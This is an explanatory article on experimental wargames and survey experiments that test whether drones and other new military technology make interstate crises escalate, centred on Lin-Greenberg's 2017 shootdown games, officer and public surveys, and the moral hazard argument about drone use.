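# Drones, cyber weapons, automation and crisis escalation: what experimental wargames have found

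## How can a wargame test whether a technology makes a crisis escalate?

A wargame is an exercise in which people play commanders or political leaders in a conflict and make decisions in those roles. Armed forces have used such games for training and planning since the 1820s, when the Prussian army adopted one called *Kriegsspiel*, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Since about 2018, political scientists have also run wargames as experiments. They give several teams versions of an invented crisis that differ in one fact, then compare what the teams decide. Much of this work tests whether new military technology makes a confrontation between states more likely to grow into a war. The technologies include drones (aircraft without people on board), cyber operations (intrusions into an adversary's computer networks or attacks on them), autonomous weapons (which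 select and attack targets on their own once someone has activated them) and other military uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

### Crises and escalation

In international relations, a crisis is a situation between peace and war in which a change in how two states treat each other can calm the dispute or lead to fighting. Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict or a widening of its area. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder. A simplified version has diplomatic protests on the low rungs, shows of force higher up, air strikes above those, and nuclear war at the top. A state escalates vertically when it moves from sanctions to air strikes, and horizontally when it answers an attack in one sea by seizing ships in another. It can do both at once.

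Two governments can place the same act at different points on the escalation ladder. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, treats escalation as a chain of actions and reactions in which each government responds to the threshold it believes the other has crossed. Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental, depending on what leaders intended. In deliberate escalation, they mean to intensify the conflict. In inadvertent escalation, they act on purpose but do not expect the other side to find the act escalatory. For example, they might send more reconnaissance aircraft to see better, and the rival concludes that an attack is coming. Accidental escalation follows from an event that leaders did not intend, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authority from Moscow,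 and the United States came close to bombing air defence sites on the island.

### What theorists expected of new weapons

Theorists had predicted nearly every possible effect of the new weapons before anyone tested them in an experimental wargame. One prediction is that cheap, low-risk weapons make leaders more willing to use force. If leaders go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose, and soldiers' deaths are the loss that matters most to them, then weapons without crews will lead them to use force over smaller matters. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, extends this argument from drones to autonomous weapons. Lin-Greenberg objects that the argument covers the decision to begin using force but explains much less about what happens once someone shoots at the machine.

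Theorists also disagree about how uncertainty affects escalation. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) sorts their predictions into three hypotheses. In the first, a government that doubts its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has a reason to strike before it loses them. It may also put forces on alert, give lower commanders advance authority to launch (predelegation), or automate the launch. These measures reduce the pressure to strike first but raise the risk of accidental or inadvertent war. In the second, leaders hold back because they cannot tell what a new weapon will do or what their rival has hidden. In the third, leaders become dangerous when they are too sure that the new weapon will work.

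Sacks argues that autonomous systems are more likely to escalate in situations where a person would hesitate, because designers often program them to decide quickly and seize opportunities. In the extreme case, called a "flash war", automated systems start and intensify fighting before commanders have time to think. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report on games run in 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raises the opposite possibility. Algorithms that process more information could make war less likely by reducing each side's uncertainty about the other. The report also objects that warnings about escalation rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and that nobody had tested them.

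Finally, new tools may give leaders more ways to respond to an attack short of war, which could let them stop a crisis at a lower level of escalation. A government that feels bound to retaliate can disrupt a computer network instead of bombing a base. The United States did roughly this in 2019, when it responded to Iran's shootdown of a Navy drone with a cyber attack.

Some of these predictions can be true at the same time. Drones, for instance, could make leaders quicker to send an aircraft and slower to retaliate for its loss. That is one reason why a general question such as "are drones destabilising?" is hard to answer, and why the experiments test narrower ones.

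### Why the historical record cannot settle the matter

The International Crisis Behavior dataset covers 482 crises between 1918 and 2016, but Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that records of past crises contain little about weapons that states have only recently acquired. Governments also keep much of the relevant evidence secret. Schneider and colleagues could find no large collection of cases in which one state hacked another's nuclear command systems, and they add that the cases that become public may be a biased sample.

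More cases would help, but they would not solve the deeper problem that nobody can observe the same crisis both with and without the new weapon. Real incidents that involve the weapon differ from those that do not in many other ways, such as the states, the place, the leaders and what happened the week before, and any of these could explain the difference in outcome.

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend wargames for studying rare events and topics where evidence is hard to observe. Tecott (2022), reviewing their article in *Article Review 157*, is sympathetic to the idea but warns that wargames "are not a research method of first resort". They take a great deal of effort, and a researcher who can get real data should use it.

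### Forms of game

The games differ most in who plays the enemy. In a one-sided seminar game, nobody plays the enemy, and the players discuss how to respond to a scenario that the organisers wrote in advance. In a two-sided game, each side has its own players. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* describes a two-sided game in which one group played a US-led NATO coalition and another played Russia, with similar menus of vertical and horizontal moves and imperfect knowledge of each other's intentions. In a 1.5-sided game, the players believe they face a thinking opponent, but the organisers have scripted the opponent's moves.

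Wargames are more realistic with two opposing sides. William McCarty Little, an American naval officer, wrote in 1912 that the power of wargames lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". But a two-sided game needs an adjudicator to decide who won. Tecott notes that adjudicators often work in haste, out of sight, and with teaching goals of their own, and that they sometimes steer events where they want them to go. A one-sided game with a single move needs no adjudicator, which is why Lin-Greenberg chose that form.

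A game's form also limits what kind of escalation it can detect. One-sided games measure how far a team escalates in response to a single provocation. They cannot show a spiral, because no opponent responds to the team's move. A 1.5-sided game has several rounds, but in the CSIS version the rival escalated whatever the players did, so the game could not show whether restraint would have calmed the rival. Inadvertent escalation is the hardest kind to detect in either form, because it requires a second party to misread the first. Accidents occur in a game only if the designer writes them in.

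### From ordinary game to experiment

Armed forces mostly use wargames to train officers, try out plans or inform a decision. For those purposes, they can run the game once with whoever is available and give everyone the same information. But if players in such a game have autonomous ships and end up at war, the cause could be the ships, an aggressive player, that day's news or the adjudicator's decisions. Some designers do vary a fact, but only in a later round or at another event months afterwards, when other things have changed too. The UK Ministry of Defence warns in its handbook that wargames are not reproducible, quantitative or predictive, and that a single run can teach false lessons. It advises repeating the game with different players or starting conditions, which experimental wargames do more strictly.

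An experimental wargame might randomly assign ten officers to two rooms, five in each. Both groups play the same government's planning staff and read that a rival's navy has surrounded an ally's island and that one of the rival's ships has sunk a patrol boat. Their packets differ in one sentence. In the first room it reads "The ship's captain ordered the shot." In the second it reads "The ship had no crew, and its software selected the target." The second room is the treatment group, which receives the fact under study, and the first is the control group.

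Assigning players to the two groups by lot gives a belligerent admiral the same chance of landing in either one. The groups may still differ in any single game, but over many repetitions temper, rank and experience even out. Playing both versions at the same time evens out the effect of that morning's news. The sentence about the crew is then the only systematic difference between the groups.

The states in these scenarios are usually fictional. This lets military officers take part without fear of revealing secrets, and makes players less likely to bring in their existing views of China or Russia. But some players may take an invented country less seriously, or decide for themselves which real country it stands for.

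Each team then has a limited time, half an hour in Lin-Greenberg's games, to write a response plan recommending a set of actions. This plan is the main outcome, and the researchers grade it by severity. Lin-Greenberg ranks a missile or bomb strike above a show of force, and a show of force above a diplomatic rebuke. CSIS instead gave players a menu of 24 options, six each for diplomacy, information, military force and the economy, and ordered each six by how escalatory they were. Menu choices are easy to count, while free-form plans let a team propose something the researchers did not foresee but require them to judge how severe it is. In either format, as Letchford and colleagues insist, players must be able to choose both mild and harsh actions, because otherwise the design determines the result in advance.

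Note-takers record the discussion. Two teams can choose the same air strike for different reasons, one out of anger and the other to destroy the weapon before its next use, and researchers can tell them apart only by what the teams say. Because note-takers leave things out, Lin-Greenberg had them ask every team the same questions afterwards. Lin-Greenberg also treats a reason that no one mentions as probably less important than one that keeps coming up. That inference is shakier, because people seldom say what everyone in the room takes for granted.

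The ten officers provide only two observations, one per room, because each team decides together and its five members no longer hold independent opinions after half an hour of argument. If the team with the crewless ship orders a strike and the other sends a protest, that is weak evidence that the ship made the difference. If one team would have struck in either version, random assignment would have given it the crewless ship half the time. Now suppose there are six teams, three per version, and all three treatment teams strike while no control team does. If three of the six would have struck anyway, random assignment would produce this pattern once in 20 draws. With ten teams, five per version, the equivalent pattern would occur once in 252 draws. A handful of teams can therefore reveal a large and consistent effect, but detecting a modest one takes far more, and busy officials are hard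 to recruit. CSIS instead counted the choices of its 29 individual players, though they had discussed the crisis in groups, which makes the sample look larger than it is.

### Wargames and survey experiments

Researchers who want many participants can run a survey experiment. It uses the same random assignment, but each person reads a version of the scenario alone and picks a response, usually from a short list. Hundreds of people can answer in the time it takes to assemble one team, so researchers can vary several facts at once and measure small effects. However, respondents don't have to persuade a colleague, defend a plan under time pressure or explain a choice. Letchford and colleagues also note that respondents may not take in the crucial sentence of the scenario. This is less of a problem in games that last for hours, and Schneider and colleagues add that a group resembles a real leader's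 advisers more closely than a lone respondent does. Some researchers therefore run both and compare the results.

Realistic detail makes it harder to isolate a technology's effect, because it gives players more to react to. Letchford and colleagues describe balancing a rich scenario against a clean comparison as a major difficulty in building their own wargame, SIGNAL. They settled for an abstract world of three countries, and thousands of people played the game, either on a board or online.

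The method took shape in 2018 and 2019. For a long time before that, according to *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021), the guild-like communities around wargames had often resisted the methods of social science. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) proposed using cheap game-building software and cloud computing to collect large, repeatable sets of human decisions. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) used the term "experimental wargame" for a smaller design, in which groups of people from the military played face to face, and compared it to a drug trial in which some patients receive the medicine and others a placebo. Lin-Greenberg had run those games in the autumn of 2017, varying whether the aircraft shot down by a hostile state had a crew on board.

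## Do players retaliate less when the aircraft shot down is a drone?

Players retaliated less when the aircraft was a drone in games that Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, ran in November 2017. All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. But seven teams is a small sample, and the two versions of the scenario differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. The strength of this evidence depends on the details of the design and on surveys in which far more people answered a similar question.

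### Why the loss of a drone might provoke less

Lin-Greenberg calls the theory behind the games "remote-controlled restraint." It predicts that a government that sends drones in place of crewed aircraft during a crisis will respond more mildly to losing a drone than to losing an aircraft with people in it.

Leaders retaliate partly for instrumental reasons. They want to prevent another attack, either by damaging the forces that carried out the last one or by showing that attackers will be punished. How hard they hit depends on how much harm they have suffered, because a response far out of proportion invites a harsher one in return. Losing a drone costs money but kills no one, so a proportionate response is small, and some losses may not seem to call for a military response at all. Leaders also worry that voters or rivals will think them weak if they don't respond to an attack. Lin-Greenberg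 expected that worry to be milder after the loss of a drone.

The other mechanism is anger over what has already happened. An attack that kills soldiers makes people angry enough to want to punish the attacker and to accept more risk to do it. They have less reason to want revenge if nobody dies.

Lin-Greenberg adds that a government can hide the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crewed aircraft, because the other side has no prisoner or body to display. The games could not test this, since in both versions the enemy's state television broadcast pictures of the wreckage.

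### The shootdown game

Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), describes the games more fully than the later article does. The 28 players had all served in the American armed forces or worked for the Department of Defense. Lin-Greenberg recruited them through veterans' groups, did not pay them, and ran the sessions at Harvard's Kennedy School and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Half were enlisted, and six held ranks between major and colonel or the naval equivalent. Half had worked with drones or in air defence and could answer their teammates' technical questions. To mix ranks within each team, Lin-Greenberg grouped players of similar rank and randomly assigned the members of each group to teams of three to five. The exception was a team of four people who had turned up without registering.

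A few days before the game, the players read about two invented Central Asian countries. Dakastan is an American ally and hosts an American air base. Katunia, its autocratic neighbour, accuses Dakastan of stealing oil from under the border, sends troops across to harass oil workers, and probably backs the group that bombed a pipeline. Each team played the planning staff at an American air operations centre in Qatar.

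In the scenario, a Katunian missile brings down an American reconnaissance aircraft patrolling inside Dakastan's airspace. Part of the wreckage falls in Katunia, and Katunia's defence minister congratulates the forces responsible. The teams had 30 minutes to advise the American air commander on what to do about the wreckage and what retaliation, if any, would be appropriate.

Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator, an unarmed drone that costs a little over $4 million. Three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed aircraft that does the same job and costs $17 million, and that all four of its crew had died. In that version, the crew's remains fell in Katunia and state television showed them. The loss of a crewed aircraft often combines deaths, public humiliation, bodies to bring home and a higher cost, so it was realistic to include them all. But the games alone cannot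 show which of them influenced the players.

### What the teams recommended

Lin-Greenberg recorded each team's plan and the concerns that its members raised.

| | Drone shot down (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft shot down (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a mission to recover wreckage or remains | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
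| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Feared that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Feared that a mild response would look weak | 3 | 2 |

None of the four teams that lost a drone wanted to ignore the shootdown. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the shootdown. Another wanted a condemnation at the United Nations, and sanctions if Katunia kept its anti-aircraft missiles near the border. It would also send fighter jets to escort future drones and threaten force if Katunia fired again. A third proposed a formal protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight to show that the United States would not back down. The fourth planned to fly a show of force near the disputed area.

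According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, the team that chose the show of force had first agreed to destroy the missile site, but its members changed their minds when they began to worry about escalation. They decided that flying there would prove they could destroy the site, while avoiding the consequences of a strike.

All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes, but their plans differed. One considered attacking the missile launchers but chose to bomb air force hangars instead, because mobile launchers are hard to find and have soldiers around them. Another would hit a single missile battery with weapons fired from inside Dakastan's airspace. The third planned no retaliatory strike, even though an Air Force officer on the team had said, "If they shot down our service members, we retaliate." It would send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies and strike only forces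 that got in their way.

That officer's team settled on a plan that was escalatory mainly because it included recovering the bodies. When a crewed aircraft crashes in hostile territory, the government may have to cross a border and fight to recover the crew. Two of the three teams were ready to do so. The third decided to ask Katunia for the remains through diplomatic channels, partly because it assumed that the Katunians had already moved them. Lin-Greenberg treats a recovery mission as a sign that players had become more willing to take risks, and some of their discussion supports this. But players also called recovery a duty, and one said that leaving the bodies would look weak.

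None of the teams felt that way about the wrecked Predator. Three of the four thought that Katunia might learn something from it, but judged that the secrets were not worth a raid or an air strike. Lin-Greenberg's two accounts differ on how the teams responded. In the article, two teams leave the wreckage where it is, one asks for it back, and one would recover or destroy it if that were easy. In the dissertation, two leave it and two ask for it back. The difference is small, but it shows how much the record of a free-form game depends on how someone reads the notes.

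### What the players talked about

The teams that lost a drone joked about it. One player asked where to bury the survivors, another suggested sending Katunia a bill, and a third said Katunia was helping the Air Force retire its older drones. One player described the Predator as "a mostly disposable asset", and nobody on these teams talked about punishing anyone.

However, three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak, about the same proportion as among the teams that lost a crew. Several players argued that if the United States did nothing, Katunia would shoot again, perhaps at an aircraft with people in it. Contrary to Lin-Greenberg's theory, losing a drone did not make players less anxious about their country's reputation. They thought a protest and some visible military activity would be enough to protect it. The results did support the other part of the instrumental mechanism,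 since every team that lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces and no drone team did.

The teams that recommended strikes also saw the danger. In the team that chose the single missile battery, an Air Force aviator ruled out doing nothing, while an enlisted soldier objected that any response might take the United States into a war with Katunia. A cyber operations officer wanted to move forces into position first and use them only if Katunia did not change its behaviour. An Army officer thought one battery was too little and wanted to destroy a whole company of launchers or their command system. The final plan fell between the two officers' proposals. Some players in the drone teams also proposed a strike, but their more senior teammates talked them out of it. Each version of the game had players who argued for force and players who argued for restraint, but the versions differed in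 which side persuaded the rest of the team.

The evidence for anger is weaker. An Army colonel in one of the crewed-aircraft teams said "the gloves are off", and the tone of those discussions was harsher. But no player used words such as "vengeance" or "reprisal", which Lin-Greenberg suggests military training in the laws of war discourages. Most of the discussion concerned what Katunia would do next, but this is hard to interpret because an angry officer in a planning meeting will usually look for a strategic reason. The drone teams' jokes show that they were not angry, but we cannot determine from the transcripts how much of the other teams' willingness to strike came from anger.

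*Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) uses a similar pair of motives, reputation and revenge, to explain why the American public might support escalation after an attack on troops stationed abroad. According to the paper, policymakers mostly assume the public will react this way, but earlier research found that casualties during a war reduce support for intervention. Deaths may therefore make a government more likely to escalate at the start of a conflict and less willing to continue fighting later. Lin-Greenberg's games cover only the start, because players made one decision and Katunia did not respond.

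### One chance in 35

If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had read, Lin-Greenberg's result would occur by chance about 3% of the time. There are 35 ways to choose which three teams receive the crewed version, and only one of them picks exactly the three that would have recommended strikes anyway.

That is stronger evidence than one would expect from seven teams, but it would be much weaker if a single team had been classified differently or had made a different decision. If one team's plan to fire only on forces obstructing its recovery mission does not count as retaliation, only two teams retaliated, and the probability that both would be in the crewed group by chance is one in seven. One drone team agreed to destroy the missile site but later changed its mind. If it had kept to its decision, four teams would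 have recommended strikes, and the probability that every team in the crewed group would be among them by chance is 4 in 35, about 11%.

The calculation also assumes that the two groups of teams differed systematically only in what they read about the aircraft. The schedule in Lin-Greenberg's dissertation shows that they also differed in when they dealt with the shootdown. Each session had several episodes, including one in which a Katunian attack aircraft flies towards the American base and the team must decide how to stop it. Lin-Greenberg varied the order of these two episodes so that one would not influence the other, but all four drone teams dealt with the shootdown first and all three crewed-aircraft teams dealt with it second. The crewed-aircraft teams had already spent half an hour on one Katunian provocation when they heard about the dead crew, and they may have been less patient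 with the next.

I doubt the order of the episodes explains much of the result. Lin-Greenberg told the players that two to three months had passed between episodes, and their reasons were mostly about the crew or its absence. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Still, the games alone can't rule out an order effect.

In the 2019 summary of the games, Lin-Greenberg wrote that the sample was too small for statistical analysis and that an ideal experiment would have hundreds of games. In the later article, Lin-Greenberg treats the seven teams more as a historian would treat seven crises, following each discussion from the first reaction to the final plan and asking whether the players' reasons match the theory. A count of strikes can show at most that something made the two groups act differently. In the transcripts, players bring up the dead crew when arguing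 for a strike, or the fact that no crew had died when arguing against one. The drawback is that the researcher decides which remarks matter, and here the person reading the transcripts had also developed the theory.

### Surveys of officers and the public

To make up for the small number of teams, Lin-Greenberg ran a survey experiment on 158 American military officers. Each read that a rival had shot down an American aircraft and then chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited air strike on the missile site. The aircraft was either a drone or a plane whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued.

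Comparing a lost drone with a crewed aircraft whose pilot is rescued separates the effect of having a person on board from the effect of that person's death, which the games had tied together. On average, officers chose harsher responses when the aircraft had a pilot, even if the pilot survived, which suggests that they did not care only about deaths.

The article does not give percentages, but Lin-Greenberg's dissertation gives them for an earlier sample of 78 officers and for a survey of 1,609 members of the American public. Half of the public respondents read that the rival was militarily weak and half that it was strong. The table combines these two halves.

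| | Officers: show of force or strike | Officers: strike | Public: show of force or strike | Public: strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |
| Pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |

Like the teams in the games, the officers were less willing to retaliate over a drone than over a dead pilot, but the difference looks smaller. 57% would bomb the missile site after a pilot's death, and 21% would after the loss of a drone. If each team had recommended a strike with those probabilities, the perfect split in the games would have come up only about 7% of the time. Group discussion may sharpen the contrast, but it seems at least as likely that the games exaggerate it.

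The officers' answers are also weaker evidence about surviving pilots than they first appear, because each of the last three rows has only 19 officers. Six of those who read about a rescued pilot chose a strike, against four of those who read about a drone, and a difference of two people means very little. The public sample is large enough to show a clear difference among ordinary Americans, who were about twice as likely to choose a strike when the pilot had been rescued as when the aircraft was a drone. Lin-Greenberg explains this by arguing that firing at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and that people see the pilot's survival as luck.

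The officers' written reasons again show that reputation mattered in every version. Among those who read about a drone, 42% cited the need to show resolve or protect American interests, the same share as among those who read that the pilot was captured or rescued. Among those who read that the pilot died, 65% did. One Air Force lieutenant colonel wrote that the policy response should be the same whether or not the aircraft had a crew.

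The survey software shuffled the order of the scenarios, so these results avoid the problem with the games' schedule. But the officers were students at two Air Force colleges, most of them presumably from one service, and they could not choose a response harsher than a limited strike.

An independent survey had reached a similar conclusion before Lin-Greenberg ran the games. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reported an experiment that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, conducted in 2016. Respondents imagined that the other side in a territorial dispute had shot down one of their country's aircraft. CNAS asked whether they would approve of shooting down the next military aircraft, with or without a crew, that the other side sent into the territory. Among 259 Americans recruited online, 64% approved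 if the lost aircraft had a crew and 23% if it was a drone. The results were almost the same in a group of 656 people with more knowledge of the subject, nearly half of whom had served in the armed forces.

The question was demanding, because respondents who approved had to accept that the next aircraft might have a person in it. It also came third in a series, after respondents had considered whether to deploy such aircraft and whether to shoot down the other side's. But it differs enough from Lin-Greenberg's in wording, rival and response that the agreement between them is some evidence for the shootdown result. It is the closest thing to a replication of that result, although it was asked earlier.

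### Costlier drones, repeated losses and other players

The Predator was about the easiest drone to lose without retaliating, because it was old, cheap by military standards and built with technology that was not very secret. One Army officer on a drone team said that the loss of an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify sending in special forces or bombing the wreckage, but acknowledged that this would carry a high risk of escalation. By that officer's reasoning, players held back partly because of the model of drone, and the loss of a secret one might well have led to a raid.

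An aircraft's price seems to matter less than whether anyone is on board. In the surveys, the drone was a Global Hawk, a large high-altitude aircraft, and respondents still reacted more mildly to its loss than to the loss of a crewed U-2 spy plane. But they were not told its price. The best evidence on price is from 2019, when Iran shot down a Navy drone worth $130 million and President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

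The drones lost in these games and surveys were all unarmed, except in the CNAS question, which did not specify. Arming them could change the result in either direction. Some respondents to Lin-Greenberg's public survey excused the rival because the reconnaissance aircraft had posed a threat, and more might do so if it had carried missiles. But a commander who relies on armed drones to protect troops would feel their loss more than the loss of an unarmed reconnaissance drone.

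Lin-Greenberg concedes that repeated drone losses could provoke escalation once they begin to hamper military operations. A country with few drones would reach that point sooner. The games stopped after one shootdown, but one team's plans could have led to escalation after a second. The team threatened force if Katunia fired again, so it would have had to carry out the threat or be seen to back down. It also wanted fighter jets to escort its drones, which would put pilots back within range of the missiles. A second shootdown could then have killed someone, which would have removed the reason for restraint.

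The game's result is also harder to check against real incidents because governments choose where to send drones. McDonald and Walsh (2020) argue that research may overstate how much drones increase public support for using force, because leaders may pick drones for the conflicts in which ground forces would be in most danger. Similarly, a government that sends drones where it expects to lose aircraft has already accepted the loss, so its calm response may be partly due to the choice of mission. This does not undermine the comparison in the game, where both aircraft flew the same patrol. Lin-Greenberg considers a related objection, that leaders use drones only where little is at stake, and answers that China flies them over disputed waters and the United States has sent them to the Baltic states.

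No civilian leaders played, though they would make the final decision in a real crisis and have more reason than officers to think about voters. Judging by the surveys, concern for voters would usually favour restraint after the loss of a drone, since only 20% of the public wanted a show of force or a strike, compared with 37% of the officers. CNAS found that respondents who had served in the armed forces were more likely than others to support escalation after the loss of a drone, but no more likely after the loss of a crewed aircraft. CNAS suggests that people with military experience see the shooting itself as hostile, whether or not anyone dies. In Lin-Greenberg's public survey, though, veterans answered much like everyone else.

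The players were also all American, and the evidence from India supports the theory least. CNAS put its questions to 263 people there. They too were more willing to escalate over a crewed aircraft than over a drone, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance, and they were much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone. CNAS suspects that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has made Indians used to cross-border clashes. If so, players in Lin-Greenberg's games may have shown restraint partly because the conflict was far from home, over someone else's oil field.

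*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) still makes the general claim that leaders are less likely to escalate after attacks on drones than after attacks on crewed aircraft. The games and surveys make this quite believable for American officers and the American public. The Indian answers are a reason to be more cautious about applying it to neighbours with a disputed border, a setting where many drones now fly.

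## Does milder retaliation make drone use safer, or only more frequent?

Milder retaliation makes each shootdown less dangerous, but it also gives governments a reason to send drones more often and their rivals a reason to shoot at them more often. American officers in Lin-Greenberg's surveys were more willing to do both. Whether the total danger falls depends on how many extra incidents this produces, and nobody has measured that.

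### The moral hazard argument

Moral hazard is an insurance term for people's tendency to take more risks when they don't bear the losses. Critics of drones argue that leaders who might hesitate to send a pilot along a rival's coast would send a drone, because at worst they would lose a machine. Lin-Greenberg accepts this argument. In a passage of *The Remote Revolution* quoted in Schleusener's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, he writes that reduced risks "can lower the threshold for dispatching forces", and the book predicts "more but milder conflicts".

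The rival is also tempted to use more force. A government that would tolerate the loss of its own drone may assume that others would too, and so fire on a drone when it would have escorted a crewed aircraft away. Lin-Greenberg calls this "amplified aggression".

The table works through the argument with invented numbers.

| Invented case | Flights near the rival | Share shot down | Shootdowns | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations |
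|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Drones instead, with no change in behaviour | 100 | 10% | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Drones instead, with more flights and more shooting | 200 | 25% | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Those 200 drone flights added to the crewed ones | 300 | 10% and 25% | 60 | 10% and 2% | 2 |

Ten shootdowns with a 10% chance of escalation each carry the same expected danger as fifty with a 2% chance, so a fivefold rise in shootdowns cancels a fivefold fall in the chance that each one escalates. Neither side has to change very much to produce that rise. In the third row, the sender doubles its flights and the rival becomes two and a half times as likely to shoot. In the last row, the drones don't replace anything, so they can only add danger, and Lin-Greenberg's theory does not cover them.

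The sum treats every escalation as equally bad. If escalations that begin with a drone end sooner, the third row is safer than the first even though their totals are equal. The sum also treats shootdowns as independent of each other, but repeated losses may not be.

### Do players send drones more readily?

In October 2015, CNAS ran an early two-day game on this question, called *Game of Drones*, a title Lin-Greenberg later used for an unrelated article. Four teams of six to eight people played two major powers, a smaller state and an armed group in 12 invented conflicts with each other. In each half-hour move, the teams chose their actions and control officers decided what happened. Alexandra Sander reports that the teams playing states flew drones over rivals' territory on missions they might not have risked with pilots. One major power used drones to join a conflict for which it had little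 political will. Sander concludes that drones lowered the risk of each operation but made states more likely to get into conflicts.

Every team had drones in every scenario, so CNAS had no control group, and the claim about what teams would have done without drones rests on the judgement of the people in the room. Some teams avoided drones when they wanted to look determined, because sending a machine suggested hesitation. In a dispute at sea, one team preferred a crewed patrol plane because a rival that interfered with it would look more clearly like the aggressor.

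Lin-Greenberg's seven teams faced a narrower choice in another episode of the 2017 games. Katunia was training attackers at a camp just across the border and had threatened to act against any American aircraft that came near. The teams had to photograph the camp from Dakastan's side, using the Predator drone or the crewed MC-12, which they were told had similar sensors. Six teams sent only the Predator. The seventh sent both after a Special Forces veteran argued that pilots notice things a camera misses, and because its members thought Katunia would be slower to fire on a crewed aircraft.

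This episode was not an experiment, because all the teams read the same text. It also could not test the moral hazard argument directly, because every team had to fly the mission, with or without a crew. Players did prefer to substitute drones for crews when they could, which is the safer use in the invented table. But players in four of the seven teams predicted that Katunia would be more likely to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft.

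Lin-Greenberg used surveys to test directly whether drones make people more willing to launch an operation. The scenario described a rival state that had begun developing chemical weapons and a US plan to destroy the factory. The rival had a 50% chance of attacking the American force on the way. Each respondent read that the force consisted of special operations troops, crewed bombers or drones. The 78 officers said whether they would advise launching the operation, and the 1,609 members of the public said whether they approved of it. In the public survey, Lin-Greenberg also varied the mission's chance of success.

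| Force sent | Officers who would launch | Public approval, success unlikely | Public approval, success likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed bombers | 31% | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 63% | 40% | 77% |

Officers were twice as willing to launch with drones as with crewed bombers, and a third of those offered drones gave the low risk to American forces as their reason. One Air Force major wrote that sending a drone put no lives at stake, "at least until the enemy state responds". The groups had only 25 to 27 officers each, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. But the result matters for the moral hazard argument because the mission was a raid on another country's territory. If drones lead officers to approve more such raids, the extra incidents will be more serious than extra patrols.

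The public's answers are less consistent. In a separate sample of 303 people, who were asked only whether they would launch a mission, 61% would launch with ground troops and 57% with drones, which was not a significant difference. The absence of a crew makes a mission easier to accept, but in the larger survey the chance of success mattered more than the type of force. More people approved of crewed bombers that would probably succeed than of drones that would probably fail.

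There is less evidence about real leaders. In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, Macdonald and Schneider (2017) estimated Presidents Bush's and Obama's attitudes to risk during the war in Afghanistan from the verbs in their public statements. They report in *How Will Trump Wage War?* (Political Violence at a Glance) that the more cautious Obama relied heavily on drones, while Bush was more willing to use crewed aircraft. American drone strikes rose from around 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

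That looks like moral hazard on a large scale, but the study was not an experiment, and the armed forces had far more armed drones by Obama's time. A count of drone strikes also can't show whether a cautious president used drones in place of riskier missions, which need not increase the total number of missions, or approved strikes he would otherwise have refused, which does. Few of these strikes risked retaliation by another state.

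### Do players shoot down drones more readily?

The remaining episode of Lin-Greenberg's games reversed the roles. A Katunian attack aircraft had entered Dakastan's airspace and would reach the American base in 30 minutes. It did not answer the radio and had already flown low over military posts. Four teams read that it was a CH-4 drone, and three that it was a piloted Su-25 jet. In his 2022 article, Lin-Greenberg concedes in a single sentence that players may also be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones, and cites an online supplement for the evidence. The dissertation gives a full account.

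The three teams facing the jet looked for innocent explanations, asking whether the pilot was defecting, lost or flying with a broken radio. All three sent fighters to escort it away. One would have continued the escort indefinitely unless the jet directly threatened people or forces. The other two would have fired warning shots next. One of them would have shot the jet down if it ignored the warning, and the other only if it was carrying weapons.

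Teams facing the drone were quicker to interpret the situation as an attack. One put its air defence missiles on alert and planned to destroy the drone if it approached a town or a base, and a player joked about a "turkey shoot". The other three also sent fighters first, but none planned warning shots. One would have told the Katunian government to turn the drone around or lose it, another would have shot it down if it was armed, and the third would have tried to escort it to the border and shot it down if it did not comply.

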